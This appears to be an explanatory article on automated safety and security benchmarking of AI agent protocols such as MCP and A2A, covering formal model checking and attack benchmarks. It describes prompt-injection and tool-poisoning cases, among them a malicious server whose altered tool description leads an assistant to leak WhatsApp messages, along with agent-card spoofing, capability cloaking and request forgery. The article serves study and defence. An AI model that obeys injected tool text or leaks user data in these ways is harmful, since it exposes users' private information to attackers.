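# Automated Benchmarking of AI-Agent Protocols: How to Measure Whether Agent Communication Is Safe

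## What is an agent protocol, and what would make one safe?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model plans, calls other software and acts on the results. An agent protocol is a published set of rules for how such agents find, address and instruct tools or other agents. The two best-known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 so that one agent can hand work to another. Automated benchmarking of these protocols uses software to run repeatable tests, usually in large numbers, to find out whether agents following a given protocol communicate safely. The main difficulty is working out why a test ended badly, because the fault may lie in the protocol, the software that implements it, the way that software was configured, or the language model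 that read the messages.

Both protocols have spread quickly. On 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code developers use to build on MCP. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gives a figure of over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, so these numbers show heavy use by developers but are a poor measure of how many people depend on MCP. A2A's adoption is usually measured by its number of supporters, which is more than 150 organisations according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026).

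A mishandled message is now more likely to delete a file or spend money, because more tools can change something in the outside world rather than only read from it. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a study of 177,436 MCP tools in which the share able to make such changes rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

### One request, step by step

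Suppose a user asks an assistant to book three days in Lisbon in May, flight and hotel, for under 900 euros. (Trip planning is the stock example in this literature. Kong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*, use it, and so does the US National Security Agency in the NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance document on MCP security.)

In MCP, the host is the application the user types into. It keeps the conversation history, calls the language model and decides which actions need the user's consent. The host creates a client for each outside service, and each client is a component that talks to exactly one server. The server is a program that offers tools, such as a flight search, and can run on the user's machine or remotely. Every tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its inputs, which the host gives to the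 model along with the user's request. When the model outputs a tool request, the client turns it into a message to the server.

The message follows JSON-RPC, an older convention for calling a function in another program by sending it a short structured text. For an invented flight-search tool, and without the metadata that has accompanied every request since the July 2026 revision of MCP, it looks like this:

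```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_flights",
            "arguments": {"to": "LIS", "month": "May"}}}
```

The server runs the search and returns a result, the host adds the result to the text the model reads, and the cycle repeats until the model has the information it needs. If the server needs something from the user first, such as approval to charge a card, it replies with a request for input, and the client resends the original call with the answer attached. The Model Context Protocol architecture document sets out a design principle that a server cannot read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host enforces this separation, but the model reads whatever the host has gathered from all the servers.

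To book the hotel, the assistant contacts another company's booking agent over A2A. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the protocol to four objects. The assistant first fetches the booking agent's Agent Card, a file at a fixed address on that company's web domain, which lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. It then sends a Message asking for two nights near the centre for at most 300 euros. The booking agent opens a Task, which has an identifier and moves through defined states. The Task starts as submitted, changes to working, may pause at input-required while the agent waits for a choice of room, and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The booking agent returns the Task's output, here a booking confirmation, as an Artifact.

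By design, the assistant cannot see the booking agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Ghumare says the whole difference between the two protocols is that MCP covers an agent's use of a tool, while A2A covers delegation to another agent whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. The booking agent may itself be calling MCP servers, but the assistant cannot tell.

Three other protocols appear often in the research. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), which merged into A2A in August 2025, sends messages in text and other media over ordinary web requests. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) lets agents find one another on the open internet using decentralised identifiers, which are names that anyone can verify cryptographically without a central registry. In Agora, agents generate protocols from natural language.

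Some protocol abbreviations are ambiguous. "ACP" also stands for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, and *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two in a footnote. A third ACP is the Agent Connect Protocol, which *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) shortens to "AconP", using "AcomP" for the Agent Communication Protocol. ANP may be expanded as "Agent Negotiation Protocol", though both papers use Agent Network Protocol.

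### How agent protocols differ from ordinary web interfaces

Most of this traffic runs over the ordinary web, and engineers have tested web interfaces for decades. But with a conventional interface a developer decides in advance which calls a program will make, and the program handles the reply as data. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, compare MCP with REST, the usual style of web interface, and find the main difference in control: under MCP the language model picks the next step from the text in front of it. (Their comparison also calls MCP session-based, which stopped being true in July 2026.)

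Some of that text comes from untrusted sources, and when a language model treats such text as an instruction, it is called prompt injection. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an assistant to a trusted WhatsApp add-on and a malicious MCP server. The malicious server never contacted the WhatsApp one. It only supplied a tool description, which led the assistant to expose the user's WhatsApp messages without notice or approval. To make detection harder, the server showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it with the hostile one after its second use. Keeping the servers separate did not prevent the attack, because the model read text from both.

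Authority is another difference. The user lets the assistant book a trip, the assistant passes part of that permission to the booking agent, and the booking agent may pass part of it to a payment agent. OAuth, the web's standard way of letting one application act for a user, is designed for a person approving one application's access to one service. Zou and colleagues argue that it suits chains of agents poorly, and that TLS, the encryption behind "https", ties a key to a domain name but doesn't identify who built an agent or who authorised it. Their argument calls for some caution because they are proposing their own protocol suite to fill the gap and offer a design without measurements. On OAuth, however, they cite the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a related login standard and has catalogued the same shortcomings.

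Combining protocols adds another risk. The Lisbon trip request needed both MCP and A2A, and the hotel agent's A2A reply became part of the text from which the model composed its next MCP call. Acharya and Gupta point out that an agent bridging the two protocols has to reconcile different trust models, and that attackers can exploit the gaps between them.

### Four places where a fault can lie

**The specification** is the document that states a protocol's rules, with requirement levels such as MUST, SHOULD and MAY. It is at fault when software can obey every rule and still be open to harm. The July 2026 revision of MCP partly fixed such a flaw. When an application logs in through OAuth, an authorisation server gives it a short-lived code, which the application redeems for an access token. If the application uses many authorisation servers, an attacker who runs one can trick it into confusing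 them and sending an honest server's code to the wrong place. Clients must now check which server issued a response before they redeem the code. According to the release candidate notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), this matters more for MCP than elsewhere because one client typically works with many servers. Authorisation servers "should" identify themselves in the response, but the requirement that clients reject a response without the identifier is left to a future version.

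**An implementation** is software that carries out a specification, such as an SDK or a server. The NSA gives the example of MCP Inspector, which developers use to test their servers. It accepted unverified input, so attackers could run their own code by sending it crafted messages. The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, was an ordinary bug and was fixed in version 0.14.1.

**A deployment** is a running implementation together with its model, prompts, permissions and user interface. According to the NSA, users of the GitHub MCP server gave its tools blanket access to act on their behalf in both private and public code repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could then copy confidential material from a private repository into a public one. Limiting access to a single repository would have prevented this.

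**The language model** is at fault when the messages are well formed and the permissions valid, but the model interprets the text in a way that causes harm. The standard example is tool poisoning, a prompt injection hidden in a tool's description. Acharya and Gupta report from MCPTox, a benchmark of such attacks, that 72.8% of them succeeded against o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. That figure is not a guide to current models. They explain that the attack exploits skill at following instructions. This explanation may stay relevant for longer because developers train models for that skill.

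Real incidents are not always this easy to classify. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the model followed a hostile description, which looks like a model failure. But the server had also changed that description after the user approved it, and the NSA notes that changes to an already trusted server often need no new approval. According to MCP's own documentation, which the NSA quotes, the protocol cannot enforce its security principles by itself. Researchers disagree about whether that makes the leak a protocol failure.

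### What "safe" can mean

A protocol can be safe in the sense of secure, meaning that an attacker who plants text, impersonates a server or steals a token does not get what they want. Most of the benchmarks test security, and most of the examples so far are about it.

A protocol can also be safe in the sense that honest agents do little harm when they make mistakes. Suppose the assistant booking the Lisbon hotel writes "05/06" for the sixth of May, and the hotel's agent reserves the fifth of June. Every message was valid and nobody attacked the system, but the booking is wrong. Gaire and colleagues use "safety" for failures like this one, in which a system follows correct-looking instructions to a bad result, and "security" for unauthorised access or manipulation. Their other examples of safety failures include tools called with the wrong parameters and agents stuck in loops that keep consuming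 resources. They also warn that the two categories can overlap. If an attacker plants a document in a company's files and the model mistakes it for permission to delete a database, a security breach has led to a safety failure.

Robustness to component failure is a separate requirement. Suppose the airline's server sells the ticket but its reply is lost, so the client repeats the request. The user will then have two tickets unless the operation is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The NSA observes that MCP does not directly enforce idempotency and that implementers may overlook it. A2A is more explicit on a related point. According to Ghumare's description of its rules, a program that receives notifications about a task should assume that some will arrive twice. The duplicate purchase involves no attacker and no misunderstanding between agents,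 so a protocol could pass every attack benchmark and still allow it.

The usual measure of security is the attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of attack trials that succeed. The test oracle is the rule that decides whether each attack succeeded, and the choice of oracle can change the ASR substantially.

In a hypothetical test, a poisoned flight-search tool has a description instructing the model to send the user's passport number to an outside address. The tester replaces the passport number with a canary string, a harmless marker that proves data crossed a boundary it should not have if it appears at that address. In 100 trials, the model attempts the forbidden call 40 times, and the host's consent check stops 25 of those attempts. The ASR is 40% if the oracle checks for the attempted call and 15% if it checks for the canary at the outside address. Both rates are correct, but the first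 describes how the model responded to the text, while the second describes the whole deployment, including the consent check. Neither yet measures MCP itself, because every trial ran under the same protocol.

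## Can a protocol's rules be tested before any AI model is involved?

Researchers can test a protocol's written rules without a language model. They consider every sequence of messages that the specification allows and look for one that ends in harm. If they find one, the fault lies in the rules or in the researchers' reading of them, because the test involves nothing else. The approach is decades older than AI agents, and its best-known success involved a protocol of three short messages.

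### A flaw in the rules alone

*Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (Needham and Schroeder, 1978) presents several protocols that let two computers, Alice and Bob, confirm each other's identity over a network that an intruder can tap. One uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with Bob's public key but only Bob can decrypt it. Once Alice and Bob have looked up each other's public keys, they exchange three messages containing the nonces Na and Nb, random numbers that Alice and Bob respectively generate for this one conversation.

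```
1. Alice → Bob    {Na, Alice}   encrypted with Bob's public key
2. Bob → Alice    {Na, Nb}      encrypted with Alice's public key
3. Alice → Bob    {Nb}          encrypted with Bob's public key
```

Only Bob could have read Na in message 1, so when Alice gets Na back, she concludes that she has reached Bob. Bob likewise concludes that he has reached Alice when he gets Nb back.

Bob can be wrong about who he is talking to, though it took 17 years for anyone to show how. *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) describes how Charlie, a dishonest but legitimate user of the network, can impersonate Alice. Alice starts a conversation with Charlie and sends him Na. Charlie decrypts it, re-encrypts it for Bob and uses it to open a second conversation in Alice's name. Bob replies with Na and Nb, encrypted for Alice. Charlie cannot read this reply, so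 he forwards it to Alice, who takes it for Charlie's own answer, decrypts it and returns Nb to him. Charlie passes Nb to Bob, who now believes he is talking to Alice. Lowe points out that if Bob is a bank, Charlie can ask it to move £1,000 from Alice's account to his.

Alice and Bob both followed the protocol exactly, and nobody broke the encryption, so fixing bugs in their software would not have stopped the attack. The remedy was a new rule requiring Bob to put his own name inside message 2. Alice expects Charlie's name there, so she rejects the forwarded message.

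A year later, Lowe's *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* showed how software can find the same attack. FDR is a model checker, a program that automatically explores everything a formal model can do. (A formal model is a mathematical description of a system, not a language model.) Lowe described Alice, Bob and an intruder as small processes. The intruder could intercept any message, decrypt those meant for him, replay those he could not read and compose new ones from the nonces he had learned. Lowe used FDR to check that Bob commits to a session with Alice only if she has started one with him. FDR found a sequence of eight events after which Bob commits even though Alice never tried to start a session with him. Such a sequence, called a counterexample trace, shows how to carry out the attack step by step.

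FDR found no attack on the corrected protocol, but it checked only a system with one Alice and one Bob, each taking part in one conversation. That check alone would have been weak evidence that the protocol was safe on a real network, so Lowe proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on this small one.

It is still debatable whether the original protocol was flawed. In *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, Paulson (2022) recalls that the attack annoyed Needham, and sides with him. The 1978 paper assumed an intruder who controls the network, but it offered its service to "principals that choose to communicate securely", and Charlie is not one of them. The attack works only if the attacker can also hold a valid identity. The Dolev–Yao model, which later became standard, makes this stronger assumption. Paulson concludes that a verification means nothing until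 its author has stated what it is meant to prove. For agent protocols, the stronger assumption is the realistic one because anyone can publish an MCP server or an A2A agent.

### From specification text to a model checker

*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, preprint, March 2026) applies model checking to five protocols: MCP, A2A, ANP, the Agent Communication Protocol and the Agent Client Protocol for code editors. Most of the work is translating a protocol's specification into a form a model checker can read, because unlike the Needham–Schroeder protocol, which fits on three lines, an agent protocol fills many pages of prose, schemas and examples.

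They first collect the documents and rank them by authority, with normative text at the top, followed by schemas, diagrams, and then reference software and common practice. Where documents conflict, they record an ambiguity rather than choose between them. They then extract every clause that affects behaviour, safety, authority, lifecycle or trust, and label it MUST, SHOULD, MAY or "not specified". For MCP, this gave 37 clauses from eight documents.

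The clauses then become transitions. A transition records who acts, what triggers the action, what has to be true beforehand and what changes afterwards, with a pointer back to the source text. It also carries one of three marks:

- Protocol, for a step that the specification allows, such as a client calling a tool.
- Environment, for an event without malice, such as a login token expiring.
- Adversary, for something an attacker does, such as planting instructions in a tool's output.

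These marks let anyone reading a counterexample trace see whether the harm needed an attacker or could arise in normal operation. Prompt injection is modeled as another adversary action. Because the test involves no language model, it can show whether the rules would contain a successful injection, but not how often injections succeed.

Zheng and Zhang compile the transitions into TLA+, a language for describing systems mathematically. A TLA+ description has a formula for the starting state, Init, and a formula for every permitted step, Next:

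```
Spec ≜ Init ∧ □[Next]_vars
```

The square means "always". The system starts in a state that satisfies Init, and each later step either follows Next or changes nothing. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach. TLC, the model checker for TLA+, applies every permitted step to the starting state, then to each resulting state, until it finds no new states. If an invariant is false in any state, TLC prints the steps that led there. TLC normally stops at the first violation, so one broken invariant would hide any others. Zheng and Zhang therefore run it separately for each invariant.

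The last stage tests real software. A protocol adapter, a small piece of code, translates each step of a trace into a call to an SDK or server. The MCP adapter covers seven actions and the A2A adapter covers six. The harness replays the trace and checks whether the same condition fails in the running program.

### One invariant worked by hand

Delegation monotonicity is the principle that an agent may not pass on more authority than it has. In the A2A model the invariant amounts to this:

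```
for all agents X and Y, where X ≠ Y:
    delegation[X][Y] ⊆ original_caps[X]
```

X may delegate to Y only capabilities that X originally had. Suppose A starts with "read" and "write", B starts with "read" only, and C starts with nothing.

| Step | Event | Delegated set | Delegating agent's original set | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | none | – | holds |
| 1 | A delegates to B | read | read, write | holds |
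| 2 | B delegates to C | read, write | read | broken |

At step 2, "write" is in the delegated set but B never had it. In the Lisbon example, the booking agent would only have permission to read the user's calendar but would give a payment agent permission to change it.

Three agents form six ordered pairs, and two capabilities give four possible sets for each pair, so the delegation table can take 4⁶ = 4,096 values, which a computer can go through in moments. With ten agents, the number is 4⁹⁰, or more than 10⁵⁴. This growth is why the models in the preprint have only two or three agents and two capabilities.

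The formula is flawed because it compares a delegation with the capabilities an agent originally had and ignores what that agent received for the task. TLC checks the formula as written, so it can miss a real violation or report a false one. Suppose B already has "write" permission from an unrelated job. If A lets B only read and B passes "read, write" to C, the invariant still holds. If B instead starts with nothing, receives "read" from A and passes on exactly "read", it breaks the invariant, although nobody has gained any extra authority.

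The model checker may have added little here. According to Zheng and Zhang, A2A has no rule limiting the scope of delegation, and their model includes an adversary action that exceeds that scope. The violation follows almost immediately, and a careful reader could have found the same gap by noticing that the rule was missing. Lowe's attack was less obvious because it required two interleaved conversations. Zheng and Zhang withhold their full traces, so outsiders cannot tell how many of their findings needed a search.

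### Sorting violations before reporting them

Delegation monotonicity is one of 11 principles that Zheng and Zhang call the Agent-Agnostic Security Model (AASM). Most of the others concern identity, proof of capabilities, protection of the model's instructions, user consent, audit records, safe behaviour after errors and credential revocation. Two require well-defined message formats and session lifecycles, and the last concerns whether security holds when protocols are combined. The separate Agent Protocol Stack (APS) divides what a complete protocol should specify into six layers, from transport security to audit.

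Not every principle has a basis in every specification, so each check carries a class:

| Class | Basis in the specification | Example | What a violation means |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC-MANDATED | A MUST | MCP servers must sanitise tool outputs | Non-compliance with the standard |
| SPEC-RECOMMENDED | A SHOULD or similar advice | MCP servers should enforce token expiry | Missing protection, but no breach of the standard |
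| AASM-HARDENING | None | A2A agents should not exceed delegated authority | A gap in the design |
| APS-COMPLETENESS | None, and a whole layer is thin | ANP defines only a minimal message format | A gap in the structure |

After TLC finds a counterexample, a second label gives its cause. SPEC-FAIL means the rules allow the harmful sequence. IMPL-FAIL means the rules forbid it but the software permits it. BOTH-FAIL means the rules are weak and the software is also unsafe. MODEL-FAIL means the researchers added an assumption that the documents do not support, so there is no real flaw. AMBIGUITY-FAIL means the documents do not make clear what should happen.

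The labels determine who has to act. The maintainers of an SDK can patch an IMPL-FAIL. A SPEC-FAIL has to be reported to the people who write the specification, because patching one SDK may leave every other implementation of the same rules exposed. Zheng and Zhang also advise reporting a broken MUST as a compliance problem and a hardening gap as a proposal for the specification. Maintainers could reasonably object if their software were called non-compliant when it broke no existing rule.

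MODEL-FAIL should have its own label because false attacks have a long history in protocol research. Paulson describes published "attacks" in which the intruder puts two nonces into a message field that has room for one. The formal models ignored message sizes, and researchers had an incentive not to check the results too carefully because the security community rewards new attacks.

Even with good labels, some cases are hard to classify. Zheng and Zhang quote MCP's rule that servers must sanitise tool outputs and report that the reference SDK does no sanitising. But the rule as quoted applies to servers, and a developer using the SDK could add sanitising in the server's own code. It is also unclear what sanitising would involve when the output is ordinary language and almost any sentence could influence a model.

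### How much the published numbers can support

Zheng and Zhang checked five protocols against 11 principles and report 33 violations at the specification level. They also report 42 tests on SDKs for two of the protocols and on official reference servers.

The preprint describes the Agent Communication Protocol as failing four of seven checked principles, which suggests that some of the 55 combinations went unchecked. The 33 violations therefore don't support the claim that agent protocols fail 60% of the checks. The full table is missing, and so is a breakdown of the violations by class. They could be mostly broken MUSTs or mostly absences of things the authors would like to see, which would be very different findings.

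The choice of principles matters for the same reason. Few security engineers would object to audit records, but a protocol's designers may reasonably leave them to the application. Counting their absence as a violation implies that the protocol should provide them. The property classes show this choice, but only for the few published examples.

A counterexample found in a small model with three agents is still valid, because real systems can also have three agents. However, Zheng and Zhang acknowledge that a principle that holds with three agents might fail with four, and they have no equivalent of Lowe's proof that checking the small case is enough.

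Extraction also depends on human judgement, and ANP shows how much that judgement can affect the results. Zheng and Zhang expand the name as "Agent Negotiation Protocol" and describe a white paper with vague session rules, which accounts for the highest proportion of their AMBIGUITY-FAIL labels. Other researchers use ANP to mean the Agent Network Protocol, which they describe as a three-layer design with decentralised identity and encrypted communication. If the two descriptions rest on different documents, the ANP results may not apply to the protocol most people mean by ANP.

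The implementation tests are the least settled part. According to the introduction, they confirm violations in real software, but according to the discussion, testing is ongoing and specific findings will be withheld until the affected developers have been informed. The paper does not report how many tests exposed a problem. Withholding details is normal in security research, but it means nobody outside the project can check the result. The tests are also important because a correct analysis of the rules may not hold for a program that implements them. Paulson once proved a protocol secure after replacing its unusual masking method, which he regarded as a detail, with ordinary encryption. With the original method, a single dishonest participant could obtain every session key distributed in a run.

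The preprint is more informative about individual rules, such as those of the Agent Client Protocol, which gives coding agents direct access to files. The protocol's specification requires agents to check that file access is available, but doesn't limit which files they may write or what they may put in them. It also makes permission before running a tool optional. An injected instruction could therefore lead an agent to write a script that runs the next time the developer saves work to the code repository. Anyone can check the specification for these gaps without waiting for the full results.

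### Expert threat modelling

Threat modelling is the more common way to examine a protocol on paper. Experts go through its architecture, ask which party trusts which, and list what could go wrong. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani et al., February 2026) does this for MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP. It identifies 12 protocol-level risks and assesses the likelihood and impact of each during the creation, operation and update of a system.

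This includes risks that a model of messages can easily leave out. In the WhatsApp demonstration, for example, the malicious server changed its tool description after the user had approved it, which is a risk of the update phase. Agora is also hard to check with a model checker because its agents negotiate their own protocol documents, which leaves fewer fixed rules to extract.

However, Anbiaee and colleagues draw their threats from published work, so their method is better at organising known problems than at finding a new attack like Lowe's. Ratings of likelihood are also a matter of judgement. If two teams disagree about whether a risk is "high" or "medium", they have no equivalent of replaying a counterexample trace to check.

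Anbiaee and colleagues partly close this gap by turning one risk into a claim that an experiment could refute. They argue that MCP lacks a mandatory check that ties an executable tool to its provider. If two servers both offer a tool called "search_flights", the host needs a policy for choosing between them, and a call can reach the wrong server. Their case study measures how often this happens under several policies. The result depends on the policy as well as on MCP, but other researchers can repeat the measurement.

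### Attacks in which everyone obeys the rules

*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) analyzes A2A version 1.0.0, published in September 2026, on the assumption that every party, even the attacker, obeys every MUST and SHOULD and enables every optional safeguard, including signed Agent Cards. Any vulnerability it finds therefore can't be blamed on users who left optional protections off. It counts a sequence as a vulnerability only if the sequence defeats a security goal stated in the specification, so the researchers did not choose the standard themselves.

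Language models do much of the extraction, with human checks between the stages. They turned the specification into 929 statements and then into a state machine, which maps the 37 states an interaction can be in and the 76 transitions between them. One complete run cost about $41 in model fees. For comparison, Lotfi and colleagues cite earlier work on mobile-phone protocols that needed roughly 2,800 hours of expert annotation. The language models are used here as testing tools, and the system under test does not contain one.

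The analysis found 11 vulnerabilities. One concerns the context identifier, which lets an agent remember a conversation across several tasks. A2A ties each task to the client that created it but does not give the context an owner. Another customer of the Lisbon booking agent who learned the identifier could open a task in the same context, receive answers that draw on the user's earlier messages, and plant text that affects the user's later bookings. The attacker needs a valid identifier, so the practical risk depends on how easily identifiers leak or can be guessed.

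Another finding is that users cannot tell who will receive their credentials when agents are linked in a chain. Each agent knows only its immediate caller. When an agent at the far end needs a login, its request passes back along the chain and appears to the user to come from the first agent. A dishonest agent in the middle can keep the credentials. A further finding is that a signed Agent Card proves who published it, but not that the agent can do what the card claims.

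For these three findings, Lotfi and colleagues built formal models in TLA+ or Alloy, a similar tool. Each model produced a counterexample even with A2A's existing protections in place, and the invariant held once they added their proposed fix. The other eight findings have weaker support. A language model proposed them by reasoning over the state machine, they passed further automated checks, and the paper's first three authors reviewed them against the specification.

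Five runs produced 17 distinct candidates, of which the automated stage accepted 16. In their review, the authors judged 11 of those to be real, one a duplicate and four false because an existing rule already prevented the attack. Excluding the duplicate, precision is 11 out of 15, or 73.3%. The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of real flaws that a method finds. At this precision, an F1 score of 84.6% requires 100% recall. Nobody has a complete list of A2A's flaws, so recall here can only refer to flaws among the tool's own candidates. The precision figure is useful, but the F1 score adds no evidence about what the tool missed.

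Lotfi and colleagues got worse results when they gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification and asked it for attacks. It proposed nine over two runs, but their verification rejected them all, mostly because the model had overlooked a rule that blocked the attack. The state machine evidently helps, but it can be incomplete. On 14 older protocols with known state machines, the pipeline recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, and a missing transition can cause it to miss an attack.

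The overlap with the earlier preprint is more persuasive than either study's total. Zheng and Zhang had also reported that A2A leaves delegation unconstrained and that nothing proves an agent's advertised capabilities. Lotfi and colleagues, who do not discuss that preprint in their related work, reached similar conclusions with a different method and a stricter definition of a flaw. They reported the context and identity findings to A2A's maintainers, who have responded and are working with them on the specification.

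### Payments and the untrusted agent

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines four protocols: x402, the Machine Payments Protocol, the Agent Payments Protocol and the Agentic Commerce Protocol (another protocol abbreviated "ACP"). It uses Tamarin, a prover that can analyze an unlimited number of simultaneous sessions. A successful proof is therefore not limited to two or three agents, although it still depends on the formal model's assumptions.

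Many of their properties require that a matching condition has occurred before a given effect. For example, if a merchant delivers a service, someone must already have settled the payment for that service. Other properties require that an event happen only once, which would catch the duplicate flight ticket from the Lisbon example.

Jiang and colleagues take two precautions that make their results easier to trust. They fix each property before running the prover, and if a counterexample suggests a new property, they test it in a separate case. This prevents them from writing a rule to fit a violation they have already seen. They also check that the payment or service under study can take place in the model, because a model that allows no purchases would satisfy every rule about improper purchases.

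Of the 86 cases, 46 reproduce known problems or serve as calibration, and 40 are new findings. The known cases serve as positive controls, showing that the method detects flaws where they exist. For each violation, the researchers added the smallest missing rule they could identify and ran the proof again. They also validated ten representative findings outside the prover, though some of those demonstrations used only SDK components, data schemas or executable traces and did not attack a complete payment system.

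Jiang and colleagues assume that the agent may choose the wrong service, alter the parameters or repeat a request, whether through prompt injection or a simple mistake. This lets them test the protocol separately from the language model, because any property they prove under this assumption holds whichever model runs the agent. When a proof fails, they get a sequence of steps that leads to harm, but no estimate of how often a particular model would take those steps.

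## How do attack benchmarks for agent protocols work, and what have they found?

Attack benchmarks estimate how often an attack works on a running system, which a counterexample trace cannot show. Researchers set up agents that communicate over a protocol, attack them hundreds or thousands of times, and count the successes.

An attack benchmark needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker controls. In the Lisbon example, that might be the user's request, the hotel's booking agent or the network between them. The benchmark also needs a system under test, which can be anything from one language model in a test rig to a finished product with its own filters and consent prompts. The attack cases are the requests, tool descriptions or documents that the attacker supplies, and the test oracle determines whether each attack succeeded. A good benchmark also runs harmless tasks on the same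 system, because an assistant that refuses every request would resist every attack but be useless.

### Six attacks on A2A

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) published *A2ASecBench* at the machine-learning conference ICLR, and they believe it is the first security benchmark built for A2A. It tests the A2A project's own sample application, taken from the project's public code in September 2025. A host agent receives the user's request and passes parts of it to three remote agents over A2A. All four agents run on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. The researchers made travel, healthcare and finance versions of the application by changing the agents' instructions, tools and Agent Cards. Each domain has 100 harmless tasks and 100 cases of each of five attacks. A language model wrote the attack cases from a description of the attack and the domain. A sixth attack reuses the harmless tasks.

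Two of the attacks exploit how agents find one another. In Agent Card spoofing, the attacker publishes near copies of a genuine agent's card so that tasks go to the wrong agent. In capability cloaking, a malicious agent registers with a harmless-looking card, then does something other than what the card describes once it receives work.

Half-open task flooding and cycle overflow tie up the system. In half-open task flooding, the attacker sends many incomplete requests. Each opens a task that stops at A2A's input-required state and takes up capacity while it waits for an answer that never comes. Cycle overflow makes two agents depend on each other's results. For example, a hotel agent keeps adjusting its choice to the flights while a flight agent keeps adjusting to the hotel, so they never finish.

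The other two adapt old web attacks to agent protocols. In agent-side request forgery, the user is the attacker and gives a remote agent the address of something on that agent's internal network. The agent has access that the user lacks, so it fetches the contents and sends them back. In artifact-triggered script injection, the remote agent is the attacker and returns a document with a hidden script meant to run in the user's browser. Both attacks depend on the host agent to pass the hostile material along.

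Li and colleagues also tried the attacks on ANP and on LangGraph, a framework in which a developer connects agents directly, without A2A. They repeated four of the attacks on A2A with NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's filter for language-model applications, in place.

| Attack | What counts as success | A2A | ANP | LangGraph | A2A with NeMo Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Card spoofing | The agent fails to pick the genuine card | 82–83% | 98% | – | – |
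| Capability cloaking | The system stays unaware of the cloaked agent | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| Half-open task flooding | Waiting tasks cause denial of service | 100% | 100% | – | 85–91% |
| Cycle overflow | The system loops and returns no final result | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66–73% |
| Agent-side request forgery | A canary from the internal resource reaches the client | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23–48% |
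| Artifact-triggered script injection | An artifact containing a canary reaches the client | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91–94% |

The ranges cover the three domains. The A2A spoofing figure is an average across five models from 2024 and 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4. Grok 4 did best. LangGraph has no agent discovery and does not expose intermediate task states, so three of the attacks have no equivalent there. The other three worked every time without A2A, which matters for the later discussion of blame.

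### What the A2A oracles record

Five attacks reached 100% in every domain, but that result means something different for each attack. Request forgery has the most convincing oracle because the canary starts out on an internal resource. If it comes back to the client, the remote agent must have fetched something it should have refused.

The evidence for script injection is weaker. The formal definition requires the script to run in the user's browser and cause harm. In the experiment, the researchers put a test payload and a canary inside a code block in a Markdown document and counted a success when the document reached the client agent. Markdown viewers normally display code blocks as text without running them, so some users might only have seen the code in their list of hotel deals. The 100% success rate shows that no agent removed the payload on the way, which is a real weakness, but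 the test didn't measure how many of the scripts would have run.

Capability cloaking has a different problem. The attack succeeds if the system doesn't detect it, and A2A has no step that compares an agent's behaviour with its card. Any A2A application will fail this test unless its developer adds a check or its language model happens to detect something wrong.

The model had a good chance to notice the fabrication in this case, because Li and colleagues instructed the cloaked agent to invent all its data, inflate every number at least a hundredfold, and label the output as fabricated. A real attacker would leave out the label. A host that accepts output with such a label has missed an explicit warning, which is better evidence about Gemini 2.5 Flash and its instructions than about A2A.

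The researchers also measured how well the system did its harmless tasks with a cloaked agent present. The score fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. These losses are large, but the score would also fall if an honest agent crashed, and the researchers did not test that case for comparison. The losses therefore show how much the system relied on one of its three remote agents, and only indirectly how much harm cloaking does.

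The spoofing results lack a comparison with random guessing. The discovering agent must find one genuine card among ten altered copies, so an agent that chose at random would fail about 91% of the time. The reported average failure rate of 82–83% is slightly better than that. In a separate test with three, five and seven copies, the attack success rate rose from 76% to 87% to 95%. Random choice would give 75%, 83% and 88%, so most of the rise comes from having more wrong cards to choose from, though Li and colleagues take it as evidence that a few lookalikes are enough to break discovery.

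Some copies also can't be detected from the card alone, because they differ from the original only in a version number or an on/off setting, and nothing in the text shows which card came first. The simpler of the two selection prompts asks only for an agent that can do the job, without mentioning authenticity. The other tells the agent to check the publisher's signature, but the test card template has no signature field. A fairer test of A2A would include the signed Agent Cards that the protocol now offers as an option and measure how often agents check the signatures.

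The flooding result depends on how many waiting tasks count as denial of service. The paper represents this threshold with a symbol but gives no value, and a low threshold would make the attack easy. Cycle overflow has a clearer criterion, which is whether the system returns a final result within its allowed steps.

### Whole products and single models

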